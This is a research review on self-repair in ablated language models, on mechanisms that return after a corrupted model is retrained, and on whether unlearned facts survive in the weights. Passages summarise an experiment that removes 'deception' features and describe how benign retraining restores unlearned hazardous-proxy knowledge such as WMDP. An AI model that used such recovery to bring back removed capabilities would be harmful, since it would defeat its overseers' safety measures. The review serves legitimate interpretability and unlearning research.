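Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, and for all of them when they set the output to zero, as pruning does. Some of what a pruned model can still do may therefore come from rescaling.

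Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The paper treats this figure as rough, partly because the values for individual tokens had to be capped at 0% and 100%. It also describes the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model recovers 60% of a head's direct effect and 30 percentage points of that come from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

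The erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in whole MLP layers was concentrated in a few neurons at a time. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. Rushing and Nanda call this loss of the subtraction anti-erasure. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons often made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect.

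The neurons that made the repair varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, even the neuron that appeared most often among the ten strongest repairers was there for only 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest how real takeover could happen. In their "iterative inference" hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. A name mover would then both copy "Mary" and cancel a signal that a name is still needed. Without the name mover, the signal would remain, and a later head that responds to it would copy the name. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names, which supports the hypothesis. But some kinds of head, including those that attend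 to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis can't cover every case. They conclude that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

### A scale for the signal that remains

In a 2026 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They say that later components are already coupled to the component the researcher removes, and that the ablation makes this coupling visible.

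They tested four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on judging whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Madrid". For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs depending on the model. The margin is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

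The paper identifies a "core" of one or two MLP neurons in each model. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement reduced the margin, summed over the two statements in a pair, by 52.7% to 56.6%. The paper describes this reduction as the share of the effect that the core carries. But the swap also adds the opposite signal, so removing the core's signal alone should reduce the margin less. In Mistral, the swap lowered the summed margin from 11.59 to 5.03. If the margin changes linearly with the core's signal, removing that signal would leave 8.31, a loss of about 28%. The paper doesn't make this calculation, but the lower figure is closer to what "removing the core" usually means.

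To measure how much signal an ablation leaves, Ahmad and colleagues define a dose, $\lambda$. Let $a(x)$ be a neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Fixing the neuron at a value $v$ then gives

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint between them, which favours neither answer.

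Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives $2 \times 4/(-4) = -2$, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. For the false statement, $\Delta = 4$, so zero ablation gives a dose of +2, twice the normal signal for the right answer. Zero ablation makes the neuron useless for telling the two statements apart, but it also pushes both towards "false".

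Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the dataset is balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for pairs with a small contrast. Ahmad and colleagues found values as large as 5.1. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 when the replacement comes from a statement with the same answer, and near −1 when the answer is the opposite. This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, although the unrelated text in their experiments has no matched partners to define the scale.

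### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond to the dose. They call each of these a direction: an MLP neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a combination of channels or neurons, each with a fixed output vector. They held the core at dose $\lambda$, gave the direction $r$ the activation it would have on the partner statement (with the partner's core held at the mirror-image value), and recorded how much the margin fell. This fall is the direction's contribution, $E_r(\lambda)$. It is positive if the direction supports the correct answer and negative if it opposes it. Their proposed law is

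$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, so it must come from other sources. The slope $\gamma_r$ is the direction's coupling to the core. When the core's signal falls, a direction with a positive slope (a relay) contributes less, and one with a negative slope (a counterweight) contributes more.

Neuron 8,773 in layer 31 of Mistral is a clear example of a counterweight. Its output promotes "false", but in the intact model it opposes the correct answer on both true and false statements. Its fitted slope is −0.399, with an intercept of −0.404 for true statements and −0.382 for false ones. With the core intact, the fitted line for true statements gives $-0.404 - 0.399 = -0.80$, and the measured value is −0.77. The table compares the line with the measurements at other doses.

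| Dose $\lambda$ | Line, true statements | Measured | Line, false statements | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| −1 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 | +0.81 | +1.24 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 | +1.61 | +1.75 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 | +2.41 | +1.73 |

The neuron's opposition falls by about half when the core is neutral and disappears when the core carries the opposite signal. Beyond a dose of −1, the neuron's contribution no longer follows the line, first rising faster and then leveling off. Those doses push the core past its activation on either statement, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

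If this neuron started responding only once the core's signal had fallen to zero, its contribution on true statements would still be −0.77 at a dose of +½, whereas the line predicts −0.60. Ahmad and colleagues set the line before running the doses of +½ and −½, and its largest error was 2.1% of the range of the neuron's response. The neuron therefore responds while the core still favours the right answer.

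This is good evidence against a sharp threshold that is the same for every statement. But each measurement is an average over hundreds of pairs, so the averages could still lie close to a line if the neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. The data also don't favour a straight line over a gentle curve. Across all the directions, curves with a squared term predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, with errors measured in standard errors. The evidence supports a gradual average response, which a line approximates fairly well.

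### How many directions follow the law

Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The fitted lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variance at the half doses, which were not used in the fitting.

The count of 68 should be read cautiously because the test checks only whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the response follows a straight line. Another counterweight in Mistral opposes the correct answer even more strongly than neuron 8,773, but the line predicted its contribution at the half doses no better than its average contribution would have. Ahmad and colleagues also selected directions whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for these models as a whole.

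The paper gives two more reasons to think that the coupling exists before any ablation. The versions of the models without instruction tuning show the same response, and directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output vector tend to have steeper slopes. The second result suggests that the slope reflects how the model is wired and isn't just produced by the experiment. But it doesn't settle whether compensation starts after the ablation, since a backup that switches on when the core fails would also need to detect the core's output.

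In these results, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons checked. This is compatible with what Rushing and Nanda found, because deletion tends to shrink the residual stream, while exchanging one natural activation for another does not necessarily do so.

### The heads in the name task

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the components. They treated two of the name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core, and shifted their outputs in steps towards what they would be if the two names were swapped. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, so they can respond to the change. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all of those were counterweights. The ten include seven backup name movers, five of which followed the law.

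Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next steepest. So the largest response came from a head that suppressed the correct name less after the ablation. The other negative name mover, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7, so these heads also affect one another.

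But the results for individual heads depend heavily on the measurement from the intact model, which has more than a third of the weight in the fits. Without that measurement, two of the later heads no longer had a reliable slope, and one head appeared to have one even though it comes before the core and so can't respond to it.

### Standing counterweights and dormant backups

Standing counterweights explain why late MLP layers and negative name movers oppose an answer before the ablation and oppose it less afterward. Ranking heads by how much their ablation effect grows, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does to find backups, can miss these components, because their effect may shrink when they oppose the answer less. A dormant backup better explains a head that contributes almost nothing in the intact model and starts performing the removed head's function after the ablation.

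Head 10.6 may be such a case. Its direct contribution tripled under zero ablation of all three name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012, which they could not distinguish from zero. The third name mover, 10.0, can't explain the difference, because it is in the same layer as 10.6 and so doesn't affect it.

The difference between the ablations might explain it. Between +1 and −1, the dose changes which name the name movers favour, but they still write something about both names. Setting their outputs to zero removes everything they write. A head that responds to the absence of any copied name could therefore stay inactive over the whole dose range and switch on under zero ablation. The ablations differ less for a single neuron, because its activation is one number and any replacement lies on the same scale, whereas a head's output is a vector and zero need not lie on the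 line between "Mary" and "John".

Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out a component that is uncoupled in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. A more direct test would reduce the name movers' whole output to zero in steps and plot each backup's contribution for individual sentences. The contribution of a dormant backup would stay flat and then rise, while that of a backup already coupled to the name movers would change from the first step.

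Until someone runs such a test, the dose account is best supported for the true/false task, and that support comes from one preprint about one output token. Even on that task, counterweights explain only part of what the models retain. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues compared with the base models restored about 6% to 11% of the margin that changing the core removed.

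### Three parts of what is left

A model's remaining ability after an ablation can therefore come from up to three sources. Some components supported the answer before and still do, independently of the removed neurons. Others opposed the answer before and now oppose it less. Still others took on new work after the ablation. Only the contribution from the first group is clearly persistence of the concept.

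A model's behaviour can survive an ablation without the concept surviving, if the ablation also weakens neurons that opposed the ablated ones. Suppose a late neuron lowers the score for "place" whenever earlier neurons raise it. With the earlier neurons removed, the late neuron lowers the score less, so the remaining evidence for "place" may be enough for the model to still label Damascus a place. No component has taken over recognising places or become better at it.

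The word "counterweight" covers any direction with a negative slope, so it can hide these differences. The fitted lines for three counterweights in Mistral show how much they can differ.

| Direction | Contribution, core intact | Contribution, core neutral | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8,773, layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | Opposes the answer less |
| Neuron 4,907, layer 24 | 0.00 | +0.10 | Starts to support it |
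| Direction in head 20, layer 22 | +0.22 | +0.30 | Supports it more |

By the fitted line, neuron 4,907 contributes nothing while the core works and supports the answer when the core is neutral, as a dormant backup would. In the dose account, the neuron was already active before the ablation. It carried separate evidence for the answer, worth about +0.10, and its opposition to the core cancelled that evidence almost exactly. Neutralising the core removed the opposition and left the evidence. Whether this is persistence or takeover depends on whether the support counts as existing before the ablation, when its net effect was zero. The definition used here classes it as takeover because the neuron mattered little before and matters now, even though it hasn't learned or switched to anything new.

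The same ambiguity affects the freezing test on GPT-2's backup heads. The part of their contribution that depended on a change in their output counts as takeover under the definition, but it may come from both heads that switched on after the ablation and heads whose output had always varied with that of the name movers.

Nobody has measured the three parts separately for location names. Released opposition could have contributed to the tagging that DistilGPT2 could still do just after Lo and colleagues pruned it, though probably less than in an experiment that removes only the core, because the pruning may also have removed many counterweights. Lo and colleagues ranked neurons without considering their effect on the output, so a counterweight for places could rank as high as the neurons it opposed.

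## Which mechanism returns when a damaged model is retrained

Retraining can also teach a model a new way of giving the same answers. To tell this from a return of the old way, researchers have to compare the internal workings of the retrained model with those of the original.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, damaged GPT-2 small by training it on wrong answers to the name task, then retrained it on right ones. Wang and colleagues had already worked out what many of the model's heads do in this task. After retraining, the original heads returned to their original behaviour.

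### Training GPT-2 to give the wrong name

The correct training set had 6,360 sentences like "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca". In one corrupted version, every sentence ended with the repeated name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"). In another, every sentence ended with a random name not already in it, such as "Stephanie".

Five epochs of training on the repeated-name version moved the average margin from 3.55 to −11.06, which makes the wrong name about 60,000 times as probable as the right one. Chhabra and colleagues traced the damage to particular heads. Head 9.9, a name mover that had raised the right name's score, now lowered it and raised the repeated name's score. The effects of the negative name movers also reversed.

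The random-name version did subtler damage. After three epochs, the model still ranked "Mary" first on a prompt about John and Mary, with a logit of 21.70, but "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the prompt, had 21.40. Head 9.9 no longer copied the right name because the earlier S-inhibition heads now steered attention away from both names instead of only the repeated one.

Chhabra and colleagues then retrained both models on the correct sentences, for as many epochs as the corruption had lasted, and performance recovered. In the model that had learned random names, head 9.9 again attended to the right name and copied it, more strongly than in the original GPT-2. They report similar results for other heads and for the other corruption. When they searched for the circuit again in each retrained model, they found one much like the original, with some extra heads. These circuits had a faithfulness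 of 95% and 96%.

The same pattern appeared on a second task. After "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17", GPT-2 should predict a two-digit number above 13. The score is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. Three epochs of training on examples in which the war ended before it started brought the score to −97%, and three epochs of correct examples then brought it to 94%. By itself, the circuit found in the retrained model achieved 88% of that score. The MLP in layer 9 favoured later years in the original model, earlier years in the corrupted model, and later years again after retraining. Head 9.1, which attends to the starting year, dropped out of the circuit in the corrupted model and reappeared in the retrained one.

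### How to tell whether it is the same circuit

The faithfulness scores don't show whether the old mechanism returned. They measure how well a circuit accounts for the model in which the search found it, and an entirely new circuit could also score 95%. Better evidence comes from which heads the circuit uses and what each one does. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and there is no particular reason that a solution learned from scratch would use head 9.9 to copy the name.

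Training on correct sentences also produces extra heads and stronger copying in an undamaged model, so these changes aren't signs of a different mechanism either. Three epochs raised the margin of an undamaged GPT-2 to 11.56. The circuit found in that model produced a margin of 11.50, and running only the original circuit's heads came within 2.2 of it. Head 10.10 changed from a backup to a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. A retrained model should therefore be compared with an undamaged model given the same extra training. On the year task, such a model scored 95%, almost the same as the retrained one.

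Differences between circuits can also come from the search used to find them. For the year task, Chhabra and colleagues used an automatic method that ranks connections by averaged gradients. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that this method finds significantly different circuits when run on a new sample of the same kind of data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that in GPT-2 small, on both of these tasks, the importance of a connection varies between inputs even when computed exactly. It suggests that a stable core of the circuit may remain while the periphery changes. A difference of a few heads between the old circuit and the new one is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two searches of the same model differ.

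Running the old circuit in the new model avoids the need for a new search. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using a task where the model reads what each box contains and then names the object in one of them. In Llama-7B, 72 heads were enough to match the full model's accuracy of 66%. Three fine-tuned versions of the model kept 88% to 97% of their accuracy when all heads except those 72 were mean-ablated. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search in two of the fine-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, so comparing only the circuits' sizes would have exaggerated the change.

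They also introduced patching between models, which copies a component's activation from one model into another while both process the same input. In the better-performing fine-tuned models, they took the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer and copied them into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to the level of those models. Prakash and colleagues point out that this could have failed, because the models could have encoded the same information along different directions. A successful transfer is therefore good evidence that the two models use compatible signals, but a failed one could mean either that the second model uses another mechanism or that it uses the same mechanism along other directions.

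Chhabra and colleagues used this method to locate the damage. They copied each head's attention pattern from a corrupted model into the original GPT-2, and the patterns that changed the margin most came mainly from heads in the known circuit. They report the same test for models trained only on correct sentences, but not for the retrained models, where it would have been most useful. If head 9.9's output from a retrained model could replace its output in the original GPT-2 without hurting performance, that would show the head was again producing the name in a form the original model could use.

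Another drawback of patching is that it usually replaces part of the residual stream and so overwrites information from earlier layers, as Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They swap component weights between models instead.

Another approach is to compare whole layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two models on the same inputs, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is

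$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score doesn't change if one model's activations are rotated, so it can detect a match that patching would miss. But it can also be too coarse. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), CKA stayed near 1 throughout an experiment that trained a model once to forget some material and then retrained it. A score that hardly moves when the model forgets can't show that the old mechanism has come back.

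CKA also needs a baseline. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) trained several image models of the same design from scratch on the same data. For one design, these models differed so much that an unlearned model resembled one of them as much as the others did, or slightly more. The study therefore looks for features that recur across many retrained models.

### The old weights were close by

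Chhabra and colleagues corrupted the model by fine-tuning it at a low learning rate, for about 1,900 weight updates in the random-name case and 3,200 in the repeated-name case. They deleted nothing, so everything pretraining had built was still in the weights, somewhat altered, and retraining may only have had to undo the change. One could test this by checking whether retraining moved the weights back along the path they had taken during the corruption, but the paper reports no such comparison.

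Two of the corrupted tasks may also have kept the old mechanism in use. A model that has to predict a year before 1713 must still read the starting year and compare other years with it, and only the direction of the preference changes. A model that has to output the repeated name can still attend to names and copy them. When the name movers and negative name movers all reverse, much of the old structure remains with its sign flipped, and flipping it back probably takes less training than rebuilding it.

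Later training often leaves existing mechanisms in place. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened or reused what was already in the model, and one in which training on preferences bypassed an ability without removing it. The return of head 9.9 after this kind of damage is therefore expected. One cannot infer from this that a mechanism would also return after pruning, because pruning leaves no trace of the old weights.

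### A repair that left the deleted weight out

A small experiment on OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, comes closer to pruning. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that deleting a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in OLMo-1B, where zeroing the critical weights lowered accuracy on four-choice questions from about 61% to 27%.

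In a forum post from late 2025 or early 2026, an independent researcher described deleting one of these weights and repairing the model on a laptop. The deletion raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so 17.4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.) The researcher then froze the model and added a trainable vector, or patch, to the row of the weight matrix that had contained the deleted weight. Training the patch for 400 steps to reproduce the intact model's predictions lowered the loss from 7.97 to 3.23. The loss before the deletion was 2.86, so the patch reversed about 93% of the increase. Perplexity fell to 25.2, still 45% above its original value.

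The paper calls the repair a new, distributed circuit orthogonal to the original. The main evidence is that the cosine between the patch and the original row was about 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees. The patch was also nearly three times as long as the original row, so training hadn't simply put the missing weight back. Keeping only the patch's 16 largest entries made performance significantly worse.

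But calling the patch a "new circuit" overstates how much it could change. Each row of this matrix determines what the MLP adds to one coordinate of the residual stream. The patch changed only one row, so it could write only to the same coordinate as the deleted weight. It could differ only in which of the MLP's hidden units supplied the signal.

Even a cosine of zero wouldn't show that the signal was new. Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation, and the deleted weight was on the first. A patch that puts an equal weight on the second is orthogonal to what was lost, yet it fully restores the layer's output. In a real model the units are only partly correlated, but the same problem applies. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to run the intact and repaired models on the same text and compare the values that this layer adds to the coordinate.

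The spread of the patch over many entries may also reflect the training method more than the model. Common optimisers move all the entries of a row at similar rates, so many moderate changes can repair the damage before any single entry grows large. Subramanian and colleagues found that critical weights are hard to train in isolation. Training only the largest weights in the intact OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy to chance, while training 4,096 random positions in the same layers raised it to 64%.

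The experiment covered one deleted weight and one form of patch, with no comparison patch in another row. Deleting the weight affected nearly everything the model wrote, so the weight wasn't specific to a concept. The author suspected a link to marine life because words such as "lobster" were among those most affected, but did not test this. The result shows that a model can recover most of its performance without getting a deleted weight back, but not that the model computes anything differently further on.

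### Ten rounds of removing deception features

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) repeated the cycle of removal and retraining ten times on DistilGPT2. The concept was deception, defined as giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a layer's activations down into a few active "features" from a large dictionary. In each round, Kapelko removed up to 50 features linked to deception, then trained the model for five epochs on false statements only.

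The measure of deception fell after every removal and recovered during every retraining, with no downward trend over the ten rounds. Perplexity rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko takes the recoveries as evidence that deception is redundant and distributed in the model, and the rising perplexity as a sign that deception is entangled with general language ability.

The recoveries can't support the first conclusion, because recovery is about as likely if the concept was localised as if it was distributed. Suppose deception had depended on one unit, and the first round had removed it completely. Five epochs of training on false statements would probably still teach the model to produce them, as it would teach a model that had never produced any. Telling the two cases apart would require testing what the model can do before retraining, or whether the ability returns for items left out of the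 retraining.

It's also unclear that the measure tracks deception. A feature's score is

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\max \text{ activation of } f \text{ on false statements}}{\text{mean activation of } f \text{ on true statements} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because the formula divides a maximum by a mean, it favours rare features. Take a feature that reaches 10 on one statement in each set of 1,000 and is otherwise silent. Its mean on true statements is 0.01, so its score is about 1,000, although it responds equally to truth and falsehood. A feature with an activation of 2 on every false statement and 1 on every true one scores only about 2. Removing the highest-scoring features also lowers the measure by construction, because Kapelko leaves removed features out of later calculations. And the recovery is a recovery of this score. The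 paper reports no count of how often the model actually gave false answers.

The rise in perplexity, too, may have a simpler explanation in the retraining itself. Kapelko limited each removal to keep perplexity under a threshold, and most of the increase came during retraining. Fifty epochs on a small set of false statements could make even an undamaged model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Kapelko mentions this kind of forgetting but did not run the same training on a model without removals. Kapelko concedes that the experiment also lacks a control that removes random features. If random removals led to the same falls and recoveries, the results would have little to do with deception.

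At first, Kapelko blocked the same feature numbers in every round, assuming that each number would keep its meaning. After the first retraining, perplexity rose as high as 120. Kapelko concluded that fine-tuning had changed the model's representations enough to make the old dictionary invalid. A retrained model may therefore use the old concept in a form that the old dictionary no longer detects, or the dictionary may detect something else under the old label.

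### Where scores and mechanisms disagree

The model trained on random names still ranked "Mary" first after head 9.9 had stopped copying the name, so counting correct answers on that prompt would have shown no damage. Examining the heads revealed the damage and where it had started. When several models all answer correctly, examining their internals can distinguish those that still use the original mechanism from those that have developed another. This matters because the two mechanisms may give different answers on new inputs.

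To tell whether a mechanism has returned, we also need to examine the damaged model. If the original and retrained models use head 9.9 in the same way, the head may have worked throughout, or it may have stopped and started again. Chhabra and colleagues could tell it had stopped because the head no longer copied the right name in the damaged model.

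## Unlearned facts that return when other facts are retrained

Chhabra and colleagues could recognise the old mechanism because other researchers had already mapped it. Most knowledge in a language model hasn't been mapped, so researchers can't check for it this way. Retraining on the removed material, as Lo and colleagues did with location names, can't show what survived either, because the model could learn the answers from that material.

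Researchers can test whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights by removing a set of facts, retraining the model on some of them, and testing it on the others. If the others return even though the retrained facts give no clue to them, the weights must still have contained them.

The test comes from research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Most unlearning methods use further training instead of ablation, but the same question arises about what remains in the model afterward.

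### Birthdays that nobody could guess

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what the weights still reveal. Suppose the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, and a model had learned that date. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights should afterward be no different from those of a model that had learned 1948, apart from random variation. In symbols,

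$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $Y$ the answer. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with the held-out test.

Their cleanest dataset pairs random names with random years of birth, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965", so knowing one person's year doesn't help with anyone else's. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts, then applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth, which was 157 questions with four options each.

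Three other datasets cover facts that the model had learned in pretraining. One contains 20th-century events and their dates. Another comes from MMLU, a general exam, and uses different subjects for retraining and testing. The third comes from WMDP, a benchmark of biology and cybersecurity questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger cut the WMDP set from 3,260 questions to 785 to keep one question from revealing the answer to another.

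They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted facts worse while it keeps predicting other text well. RMU disturbs the activations in some layers whenever the model processes unwanted text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The main comparison uses settings that reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The measure of success is the recovery rate:

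$$\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Accuracy on the held-out dates was still high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on other material down to 25%. For the birthdays, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods.

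These rates include lucky guesses, which would be right 25% of the time. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model, after retraining, scores 88% of that, or 70.4%. Those scores are 55 and 45.4 points above chance, so about 83% of the knowledge came back. The correction matters more for the birthdays. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%. Taking the best of many training settings would lift a guessing model's score a little above 25%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model with no memory of them would have a recovery rate of around 30%. So after two of the three methods, this test detected little or no remaining knowledge of the birthdays.

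Only the birthdays allow this control, because the other facts were already in Llama 3's pretraining data. Retraining might also teach a model to exploit badly written questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Choosing by length can't work for the dates, where every option is a year, so the dates are better evidence than WMDP that facts from pretraining survived.

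### What a failed recovery means

The missing birthdays could still be in the weights even if this retraining can't recover them. To check that the test can find well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 83%.

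The test therefore works even when a model hides only some people's birthdays, but Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the model. Small flaws in the data can also affect the result. In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared twice with different years, and retraining recovered the held-out birthdays. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of that recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

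They suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove because fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model. If so, an unlearning method that succeeds on recently taught facts may fail on older ones.

### Why one fact can bring back another

Retraining on one fact can only uncover another if something common to both was hiding them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how this can happen in a small model that forgets old facts by accident while it learns new ones. The model looks up each fact by a key,

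$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. Training on new facts therefore moves the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact at a rate of roughly

$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss over the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old facts move together. The shift favours the kind of answer that the new facts have, and the model stops giving the old answers. But the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. At the lowest point, most of them still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in their own half of the vocabulary. Whatever reverses the shift for one fact reverses it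 for all of them.

Palit and colleagues saw the same pattern in a transformer trained on made-up biographies. Recall of one set of old biographies collapsed, partly returned while the model trained only on new people, and later declined slowly. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, which nothing reversed. An unlearning method should fail the held-out test if it mainly shifts all the unwanted facts together, and pass if it scrambles each fact separately. This difference might explain why the birthdays came back after RMU and not after the other methods, but that is a conjecture.

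Unlearned facts may return when a model is retrained on other facts whose questions take the same form. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a Llama-2 model unlearn ten of the authors and tested whether it could still name them from details such as their place and date of birth. They then retrained it separately on two sets of questions. The first set mentioned the same ten authors by name but asked for other details about them. The second asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the test. Although the second set contained none of the missing names, it restored more of them than the first did with all three unlearning methods they tried.

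They also retrained models that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter. Retraining on meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet") restored the old answers about as well as retraining on passages about Harry Potter. The filler contains nothing about Harry Potter, so the answers must have come from the weights. The retrained and held-out items in the held-out test should therefore have the same form, because otherwise a failure to recover the held-out items is weak evidence that the model lost them.

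### Removing a skill neuron by neuron

The unlearning methods described so far change the weights by training. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots delete neurons instead, which is closer to what Lo and colleagues did. These neurons are mostly hidden units of MLPs. Each step removes the 2% of neurons that are most active on the unwanted text relative to the text to keep. The method then scores the remaining neurons again in the damaged model, because backup components may have become active.

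Pochinkov and Schoots used this method to remove coding ability from several models. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When they limited the loss on general text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. So some neurons are specialised for code, but removing most of the coding ability also damages other abilities.

It is uncertain how lasting removal by pruning is. Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to eradicate a behaviour more thoroughly than methods that cover it up, but they didn't measure how much retraining would restore it, because of the cost. One test would be to prune a model to remove its knowledge of random birthdays, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and check whether it can recall the rest.

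### Forgetting that relearning doesn't reverse

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* looks for unlearning that relearning can't undo. In one experiment, the language model Yi-6B received 100 unlearning requests in a row, covering scientific abstracts and code, and was then retrained on all the forgotten text. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Drift" is how far the model's activations had moved from the original, averaged over layers and measured along the two directions in which the original activations varied most.

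| Yi-6B | Forgotten text | Other text | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 |
| Unlearned, low learning rate | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Then relearned | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.4 |
| Unlearned, learning rate six times higher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 133.2 |
| Then relearned | 2.1 | 1.8 | 104.6 |

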